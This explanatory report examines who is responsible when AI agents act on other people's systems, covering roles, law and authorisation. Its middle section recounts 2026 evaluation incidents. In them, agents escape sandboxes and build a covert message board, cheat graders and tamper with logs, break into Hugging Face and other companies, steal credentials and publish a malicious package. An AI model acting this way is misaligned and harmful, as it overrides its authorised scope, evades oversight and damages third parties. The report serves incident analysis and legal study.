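# Who is responsible when an AI agent acts on someone else's computer systems

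## The parties and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take many steps by itself, such as running commands or using websites. People use agents to write code, fill in forms, answer email and look for security holes. Much of this work happens on computers that belong to somebody else, such as a client, an online shop or a company that the person who started the agent has never heard of. If the agent reads or destroys something there that it should not have, the owner will want to know who is responsible.

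Law and professional practice already have ways of judging people who break into computers for a living. The judgement depends on whether the owner gave permission, whether the tester kept to the standards of the trade and took reasonable care, and what the tester meant to do. These criteria assume that the tester is a person. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that train language models, each disclosed that models had broken into the live systems of outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of those organisations.

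### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model on its own only produces text. To delete a file or log in to a website, it needs a program called a scaffold or harness, which runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools (a browser, a command line, a database connection) and a record of what has happened so far. The model's reply includes an instruction in a format the scaffold can process, such as to run a command or open a page. The scaffold carries out the instruction on a real machine, adds the machine's output to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply indicates that the task is finished, or when somebody stops it.

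Papers differ on what "agent" means. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word for the scaffold alone and treats the model as an outside service. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) use it for the scaffold and model together, as a system that can plan and act towards a goal over many rounds. The wider sense is more useful for asking who did what, because neither the scaffold nor the model acts on a computer by itself.

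*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that an agent's scaffold typically does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, while the model's output varies from run to run and is hard to explain afterwards. A user can also swap in a newer model after the scaffold's release, and the scaffold's maker then has no control over what the combination can do.

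What an agent can reach depends largely on its credentials, the passwords, keys and access tokens that computers accept as proof of permission. Shapira and colleagues ran agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. When OpenClaw runs on someone's own laptop, it can by default access all the files, credentials and services there. The team ran its agents on separate virtual machines, where an owner can grant permissions one at a time, such as read-only access to a calendar. However, it also gave the agents an unrestricted command line and, in some cases, administrator rights. A valid password works the same way whether a person or an agent submits it. An agent without a password may still get in by guessing a weak one or finding a page that doesn't require one.

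How closely a human supervises an agent depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty prominent agents. It includes only those that can make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and can change things on a computer as well as read them. The ordinary chat assistants among them carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user. Perplexity's Comet, which operates a web browser, gives the user little or no chance to step in before the task is over. Agents on several business platforms start by themselves when an email arrives or a database changes, and then run without human involvement.

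### Penetration tests and capture-the-flag exercises

A penetration test is an agreed attempt to break into a system in order to find its weaknesses. It goes further than a vulnerability scan, in which software only lists likely flaws. The tester explores the system, usually by hand, and exploits a flaw to prove that it is real. Under one definition in the *penetration testing* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, the work often involves "issuing real attacks on real systems and data" with the same tools that attackers use. The agreement separates the tester from the attacker. Before the work starts, the two sides settle the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test. Agents have entered this trade quickly, and Happe and colleagues note that Amazon put an autonomous penetration-testing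 service on general sale in March 2026.

A capture-the-flag exercise is practice for the same skills. The organiser hides a piece of text, called the flag, for the player to find. Players can find some flags without breaking into anything. *Capture the Flags* (2026) reproduces one such puzzle from Cybench, a set of challenges that researchers often use on language models. The player gets an encrypted message and the code that encrypted it. The code moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero, so that CAT becomes CBV. A player who notices this can reverse the shift and read the flag. In other exercises the flag is on another machine in a practice network, and the player must break into that machine to get it, by any method that works. The organiser built the target to be attacked, so a player has little reason to ask whose machine it is.

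Developers run such exercises before release because they do not yet know what a new model can do. Anthropic began in February 2025 with forty Cybench challenges, and it uses the results to design the safeguards for a model's public release. During these tests it turns off the filters and monitoring that normally block misuse, since they would hide what the underlying model can do. A model under test therefore has fewer restraints than the one customers later use, and containing it depends heavily on the test environment. Anthropic also has outside companies build and help run some of the tests, both to vary them and to get an independent assessment.

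This testing matters more as models become more capable. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in February 2026 that the length of security task a leading model can reliably complete was doubling every few months. But a captured flag does not prove that an agent broke in. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges and separates real break-ins from shortcuts, such as remembering a published solution. Both earn the same score, so anyone who wants to know what an agent did has to read the record of the run.

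### Who stands behind an agent

Several organisations usually have a hand in what an agent does.

| Party | Its part | Usual contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | With the scaffold's maker, the operator and the evaluation partner |
| Maker of the scaffold | Builds the software that turns the model's text into actions | With the developer and the operator |
| Evaluation partner | Builds or runs tests of a model for its developer | With the developer |
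| Operator | Sets the agent to work on a task | With the developer or the scaffold's maker, and with the client |
| Client | Asks for the work, often on its own systems | With the operator |
| Third party | Decides who may use a system that the agent reaches | None about the agent's work |

These are roles, and one company can fill several. OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent. A laboratory testing its own model is both developer and operator. Further along the chain, HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers assemble agents from templates on top of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product of platform and customer, neither of whom can fully see what the other contributed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about the whole supply chain, in which no single actor has a complete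 picture.

Texts use these labels differently, especially "deployer". In the European Union's AI Act, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) analyses, the chain goes from model provider to system provider to deployer, and the deployer is roughly the operator in the table. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the deployer adapts the model for a particular use, so it is closer to the scaffold's maker.

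One of Shapira and colleagues' cases shows how many parties in such a chain could be blamed. A person with no authority over an agent asked it to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its owner's entire mail setup. The researchers list as possibly at fault the person who made the request; the agent; the owner, who had set no access controls; the makers of the scaffold, who allowed an unrestricted command line; and the company that trained the model.

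If two parties have a contract, it usually addresses who is responsible. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared fourteen policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently give the user the rights in the output and responsibility for its correctness and legality. Anthropic's terms state that customers use its services, including "Actions" such as manipulating software, at their own risk, and cap the company's total liability at $100 or what the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit, a coding service, requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform.

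Terms like these govern the people who accepted them. Contractual duties are owed to third parties only in very limited cases (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*). A stranger whose database an agent wipes never agreed to a $100 cap and has no contract to sue on, so the claim has to rest on the general law, chiefly tort, the law of civil wrongs. The contracts may still determine who finally pays, because a company that compensates the stranger can sometimes recover the money from others in the chain.

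Strangers in this sense can be closely involved in the work. A client has a contract with the tester it hires but usually not with the developer whose model did the damage. An evaluation partner has a contract with the developer but not with the owner of a machine that its test reaches by mistake. Staufer and colleagues observe that website owners may have no relationship with an agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it. Many cannot tell that an agent has visited their site. Only seven of the thirty agents in the index published stable identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and six looked much like an ordinary Chrome browser.

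### Five senses of responsibility

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* assigns the agent "ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm" and, in the same sentence, assigns the end user "final responsibility" for using the chain of services at all. These claims conflict only if "responsibility" means the same thing in both. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several meanings of the word, and Porter and colleagues adapted his scheme to AI, using four: causal responsibility, the responsibilities of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Civil and criminal liability follow different rules, so it helps to count them separately.

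Causing something is the broadest sense of responsibility and implies the least blame. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Many things can pass this test, including an agent's command, a storm, a wrong setting on a server or a manager's decision to skip a check.

Moral blame also requires that the person could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of the care that people owe one another. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who fits an agent with the best safeguards available. Later, somebody plugs in a stronger model, which bypasses them in a way that no one could reasonably have anticipated. The toolmaker is still one of the causes of what happens next, but Happe and colleagues argue that blame would have to apply retroactively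 to a time when the toolmaker had neither the knowledge nor the means to prevent it. They also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's stricter view. When many small, innocent acts add up to a bad outcome, he assigns full moral responsibility by default to every causally relevant actor, whatever they intended. On his view, the toolmaker is responsible unless there is a reason to excuse them.

Professional accountability comes with a job. A security tester, for example, has tasks and duties, and must answer to an employer, a client or a professional body for how the work went, sometimes even when it caused no harm. Porter and colleagues say that a machine can have tasks but not duties. They add that a role must be achievable, so there is no point in making a human responsible for taking over instantly from a machine if no human can do it.

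Civil liability means having to compensate the injured party or obey a court order. In this area it most often rests on negligence, roughly a failure to take the care one owed. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), which draws on the same scheme, allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm. The usual example is an employer who has to pay for an employee's wrongdoing. The two positions are consistent if someone's wrongdoing must have caused the harm but the liable party can be someone else.

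Criminal liability exposes a person or company to punishment by the state. It normally requires a forbidden act and a mental element, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, although some regulatory offences require only the act. The same conduct can lead to a prosecution and a private claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States statute against hacking, provides for both.

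Legal liability can be badly out of proportion to fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber's self-driving unit faced no charge, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues cite the case as an example of a "liability sink", in which the nearest human bears the legal consequences of a much longer chain of decisions. An AI system bears no liability itself, since no legal system yet treats one as a person. Of the five senses of responsibility, only causal responsibility can apply to an AI agent.

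### One deleted record

Suppose a clinic hires a security firm to test its booking website. The clinic's IT manager draws up the list of machines to attack and slips in one that belongs to the pharmacy next door because he wants to know what is on it. The firm's rules require its lead tester to check who owns each machine, but she signs the list without doing so. A junior tester starts the agent. An hour later he sees the pharmacy's name on the screen, guesses what has happened and lets the agent carry on because he wants to go home. The agent gets in with a default password and deletes a customer's record to prove that it can.

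The agent's command caused the deletion, and so did the acts of all three people. The junior tester deserves blame because he knew enough to stop the agent and could have done so. The manager deserves at least as much blame. The lead tester has to account to her firm for the signature. If a court finds the testers were negligent, the firm may well owe the pharmacy compensation, even though its directors knew nothing about this and it has no contract with the pharmacy. A prosecutor would probably look first at the manager, who set out to get into a machine he knew was not the clinic's.

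Suppose instead that the manager had forgotten that the clinic sold the machine to the pharmacy last year, and that the junior tester never saw the name. Then perhaps nobody has committed a crime, and any blame is for ordinary carelessness. The pharmacy can still ask the firm to pay for the lost record.

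## What agents did on other people's systems in 2026

In the security tests that went wrong in 2026, nobody put a real organisation's machine on the list of targets, as a person did with the pharmacy's machine in the clinic example. The testers meant the agents to attack practice machines, but the agents found the real organisations by themselves.

Most of the public record comes from the organisations that ran the tests. The Hugging Face case is the best documented, because Hugging Face published an account before it knew whose agents had broken in, and outside investigators later spent several days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In most other cases, the affected organisations remain anonymous.

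### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a test.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find a weakness in a piece of software and exploit it to obtain a flag. OpenAI, which was both developer and operator, ran the test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model intended only for internal use. The research model did most of what followed. OpenAI left off the filters against misuse, as Anthropic does in such tests, and also made the models less inclined to refuse. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet, and could get software only through an internal package server.

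The agents were told to attack the practice software. One agent noted this in its reasoning when it was about to run code at Hugging Face: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF."

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' persistence to tasks that they could not solve. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during it. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether a solution uses the intended weakness, and they kept attacking Hugging Face in the hope of passing that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it, so the break-in had no effect on their scores.

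The trouble had started two months earlier, in training, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on linked files. The agent had no internet access and could not open them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the files by breaking through the package server, failed, and left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note there asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May some agents had used the server to get onto the internet.

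OpenAI staff saw parts of this. In late May an internal team observed forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the package server, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that someone or something had gained administrator rights over it, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed security evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating on this scale.

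OpenAI accepts much of the criticism in the title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It goes further in a blog post published the same day, writing that they "should have" done so.

By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet. Two days later one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They collected passwords and keys for other internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An agent running on GPT-5.6 copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one.

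The attack also affected other outsiders. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added to its first announcement that the models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They stored stolen material in one account, relayed traffic through another, and only read the contents of the remaining two. The technical report describes how an agent took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, had left open to the public. The agents then used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

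One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but continued because it could lead to a solution. Another paused over the same question until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. It then resumed, treating the message as authorisation, although the sender had no more right than it did to decide who could enter Hugging Face's servers. A few agents read the board and declined to take part, including one that described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical".

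Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its monitoring detected. Its staff shut the attackers out, and the company reported the attack to law enforcement before publishing its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had found that the attackers had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it had found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets that the public uses. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the system used or who was running it. Staff had tried to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. They finished the analysis with a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

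On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about suspicious activity inside its research network. On 20 July responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI reported the finding to Hugging Face that day and to the public on 21 July.

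The first announcement differs slightly from the later timeline. It credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in. The announcement also calls the main model "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI corrected the impression that the model was a coming product and called it a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

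### The outside investigation

OpenAI let investigators from two independent organisations examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under contract to METR for the investigation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its own reports.

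In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that used a message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had worked out a cheat that would work on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

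This is good evidence about the agents but much less useful for judging the company. OpenAI chose the week that counted as the incident, and that week begins after the May sightings, the June alert and the July outage. The investigators also set out to understand the models' behaviour rather than what the staff knew and decided. For instance, the source for the advice of 27 June is OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers. METR states that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. Even so, when the reports came out, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both their main findings and what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

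### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three break-ins among 141,006 evaluation runs. Irregular, an evaluation partner, had built all the capture-the-flag exercises involved, each with a fictional story.

Anthropic told the model in every case that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Unlike OpenAI's models, the models therefore didn't need to break out of anything to reach the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, so a model on the open internet had no list of permitted machines to check against.

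In one exercise, Claude had to attack a fictional company whose name matched the web address of a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, discovered that it could reach the real company, and attacked that instead in four separate runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic's first report called this the most serious impact of the three cases. Its later overview adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

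In a second exercise, Claude Mythos 5 attacked strangers. The model found instructions telling a fictional company's programmers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and set out to publish it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account to publish there, an email address to open the account and, at first, a phone number to get the email address. Anthropic's September assessment describes how the model tried to pay for the number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency before it found an email service that did not require a phone number.

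The package was on PyPI for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely downloads new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials back to the model, which used them to enter the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the machines it could see gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged them.

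In the third case, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into an application belonging to a real company. Later in the run, it noticed that the machine hosting the application was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and ended its attack. Anthropic first called this encouraging because the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped. It has since re-run the episode from various points, and in most of the re-runs the model kept going.

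None of the victims that Anthropic reached had noticed the attacks. Anthropic wrote to the three organisations and to Irregular on 27 July, reached two of them at first, and has since reported that it notified every affected party. Anthropic had not noticed the attacks at the time either. In that period it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs were over.

Anthropic's July search missed a fourth case because the AI agent used to pick out runs that might have had internet access overlooked some of them. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and went on to break into third parties' systems. This put the first known break-in about three months earlier than Anthropic had said in July. Anthropic then widened the search to about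 481 million transcripts, including training records and evaluations unrelated to security. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, but outsiders have to take much of this result on trust because Anthropic relied on its own model to look for that model's misconduct.

Irregular has said less in public than Anthropic. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, it described "an emerging and deeply complex field" in which stronger models need more carefully controlled test environments. It said that discovering such problems only shows the need for rigorous testing, and it promised a white paper. Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which does not settle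 how a court would divide the fault.

### How Anthropic changed its assessment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure here means a fault in how the model itself tends to act. Anthropic argued that people had given the models false information and that the models had then, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for parts of a simulation.

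Anthropic moved away from this view in two steps. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still describes a failure of operational security but adds two faults in the models. The first was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. In its full assessment on 9 September, Anthropic called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it was most concerned about Mythos 5.

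The July report relied on what the models wrote about their situation. Anthropic now thinks this was a mistake and says "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". After that report, it read the transcripts more closely, examined the models' internal activity and re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It found several places in Mythos 5's reasoning where the model saw a sign that the internet was real and remarked that its next step would work whether or not it was. A model that had simply been fooled would have had little reason to say this.

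Anthropic uses "recklessness" here to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. In law, recklessness also requires awareness of the risk. Anthropic's evidence on what the models were aware of is weaker than its evidence on what they did, and it describes its findings from their internal activity as only weakly suggestive.

Anthropic still stands by parts of its July account. It maintains that the models never pursued anything except the exercise, never worked with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. It also still thinks that the set-up contributed, through the shared name and the false statement about the internet. Anthropic has asked its evaluation partners to accept new rules that address both the false statement and the missing scope. Under these rules, every prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed and must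 give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old prompts only described the environment, and the description was wrong.

The revision deserves some weight because it runs against Anthropic's interest. A badly configured test is easier to fix, and to explain to customers, than a fault in a model the company sells. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its reading of the worst case, but they have only its summaries of the other incidents. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's published findings on OpenAI's agents do not apply to these cases.

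### The UK institute's own test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, discloses that agents in a routine security evaluation took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute (AISI) tests other organisations' models, so the developer and the operator were different in this case.

In this incident, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, as it did in all its security testing at the time, to see what the models could do under permissive conditions. The exercise was again a capture-the-flag, with the flag on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions in those runs affected real people and organisations.

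AISI gave its agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights this omission, which AISI's technical report lists among five factors that may have contributed to what happened. Another on the list is the decision to disable some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models. Anthropic's agents had been given a false statement about the internet, so in both tests the limits were mainly assumptions held by the designers.

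AISI itself found the activity, declared an incident and ended the tests. Internet access is no longer standard in its security evaluations. Two analyses of the model's behaviour came out on 23 October, an assessment by Anthropic and an independent report that AISI has put on its website.

### Web forms, fees and access tokens

The remaining cases are smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers Claude's actions during evaluations and while Anthropic's staff were using it. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to get data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits on a web-fetching tool.

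Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company calls the real-world impact "minimal" and considers the behaviour much less severe than the four break-ins. Readers cannot check that judgement case by case, because Anthropic withholds the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

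| Case | Who set the task | What the agent was told | What it did | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | To exploit practice software; its sandbox had no direct internet access | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face; agents took credentials, private code and some data | Hugging Face, which announced the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |
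| Company with a fictional namesake | Anthropic, in an exercise by Irregular | That it was in a simulation without internet access; no scope | Opus 4.7 took user data and deleted records | Anthropic, 24 July |
| Malicious package on PyPI | Anthropic, in an exercise by Irregular | The same | Mythos 5 published a package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | PyPI's systems removed the package after about an hour; Anthropic found the run on 24 July |
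| Research model that stopped | Anthropic, in an exercise by Irregular | The same | Broke into one company's application, then ended the attack | Anthropic, 24 July |
| Early Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, in an exercise by Irregular | That it had no internet access; no scope | Broke into third parties after it could not abort the task | Anthropic, August |
| UK test | AISI | To find a flag on a simulated network; no rules for its internet access | Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs | AISI, which disclosed it on 4 August |
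| Smaller cases, some on US government websites | Anthropic, in evaluations and internal use | Various tasks | Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and worked around access restrictions | Anthropic, which reported them on 9 October |

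## Authorisation: who may permit an agent to enter a system

Authorisation is permission to use a computer system from someone who has the right to give it. Its scope is the systems and actions it covers. In the clinic example, the IT manager could authorise the testers to attack the clinic's booking website, but not the pharmacy's machine.

Authorisation is easy to judge in the break-ins of 2026, because neither Hugging Face nor the companies that Anthropic's models entered had agreed to an attack. It is harder to judge when someone gave permission but may have had no right to. For instance, a customer may send an agent into an online shop with her own password after the shop has told the agent's maker to keep out.

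### What counts as permission in law

The CFAA punishes anyone who obtains information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they have. An owner who sues must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Congress passed the statute in 1986 without defining "authorization", so courts have had to work out what it means.

The Supreme Court's main decision is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login and the right to run such searches, but his department forbade them for private purposes. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) explains that the Court's test is whether a gate is up or down. A person either can or cannot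 enter a system, and once inside either can or cannot enter a particular area. The department's policy restricted Van Buren's reasons for searching, but it did not close any part of the database to him. The majority worried that if breaking a rule about purpose were enough, an employee could commit a federal crime by reading the news on a work computer. The Court left open whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password check, or whether a contract or written policy can also close one.

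In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered whether a company could keep entering Facebook accounts with only the users' permission. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social networks together in one place. Facebook users let it into their accounts, and it used them to send out advertisements for itself. Facebook wrote to Power telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on. The court held that after the letter Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own pages, and Facebook, which kept those pages on its servers. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out even though his friend still wants him to open the box.

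Some websites do not restrict access. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) the Ninth Circuit did not regard copying data from public pages as access without authorisation. hiQ still had a $500,000 judgment entered against it for breaking LinkedIn's user agreement. The decision helps an agent that only reads public pages, but it probably does little for one that takes control of an unprotected application, as OpenAI's agents did on Modal, because an owner who fails to secure an application has not given strangers permission to run commands on it.

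Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access of that kind to the program or data and has no consent from anyone who does. An owner can therefore permit one kind of access and refuse another. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this definition to an American Express employee who had looked at customer accounts that were not part of her work. It held that her right to open some accounts did not extend to others of the same sort. Consent can also be implied. In 2006 an English court held that anyone who runs an email server ordinarily consents to receiving email, but that this consent did not cover the roughly five million messages a teenager had sent to disrupt his former employer.

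In 1997, in a case much like Van Buren's, an English court cleared two police officers who had asked a police computer operator to look up cars for private reasons. The House of Lords later thought this outcome was probably right, because the operator had answered what looked like a routine request and had stayed within his own authority. A court cannot apply that reasoning to an AI agent in the operator's place, because the agent has no authority of its own to examine. The court has to look at the people around the agent instead.

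A person can also commit the UK offence without getting into a system. They commit it by causing any computer, including their own, to perform a function with the aim of getting access that they know is unauthorised, so a failed attempt to guess a password can be enough.

### Consent covers only what the client controls

In the early hours of 11 September 2019, sheriff's deputies found two men inside the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a security company that Iowa's state court administration had hired to test its buildings and computers. They showed the deputies a letter of authorisation, and the state officials it named confirmed the job by phone. The sheriff then arrived and said that the courthouse belonged to the county and that the state had no right to let anybody break into it.

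Both men spent most of a day in jail on burglary charges. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. Six years later the county paid them $600,000 to settle their lawsuit over the arrest.

The state's officials had reason to think they could order the test, since the state's courts sat in the building. But the county owned the building, and nobody had told the county about the test. The officials also said afterwards that they had not meant to permit a forced entry at night, so the scope of the permission was also disputed. No court ever decided whose consent the testers needed.

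On a shared web host, one server may hold the websites of hundreds of businesses. A clinic that rents space there can let testers attack its own pages and database. It cannot consent to an attack on the operating system, which the other tenants also depend on, even if a flaw there is the easiest way to reach the clinic's data. Permission from the host might solve that problem, but the host's contracts with the other tenants may not allow it to expose their records. Large cloud companies publish standing rules for such tests. Amazon Web Services lets customers test what they run on many of its services without asking first, but not the infrastructure that customers share.

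An agent can also cross from one tenant's systems to another's by mistake. The internal research model in Anthropic's third case was attacking a practice machine configured to run for only 24 hours, which shut down in the middle of the exercise. While looking for it, the model scanned neighbouring network addresses and found other running machines. According to Anthropic, the model inferred that these were targets for other contestants and that it was free to attack them, but they belonged to unrelated third parties. On a public cloud, the machine at the next address usually belongs to a stranger, so its closeness to a permitted target is not evidence that the agent may enter it.

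### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A customer of an online shop controls her account, but the shop controls the servers that hold it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about whether the customer's permission is enough for an agent to use her account.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, which the courts call the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. The Assistant did neither. Browsers normally send websites a short piece of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this string, so Amazon could not tell its visits from a human customer's and block them.

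Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. It sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October 2025 and sued on 4 November under the CFAA and a similar California statute. Amazon argues in the complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), that a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful.

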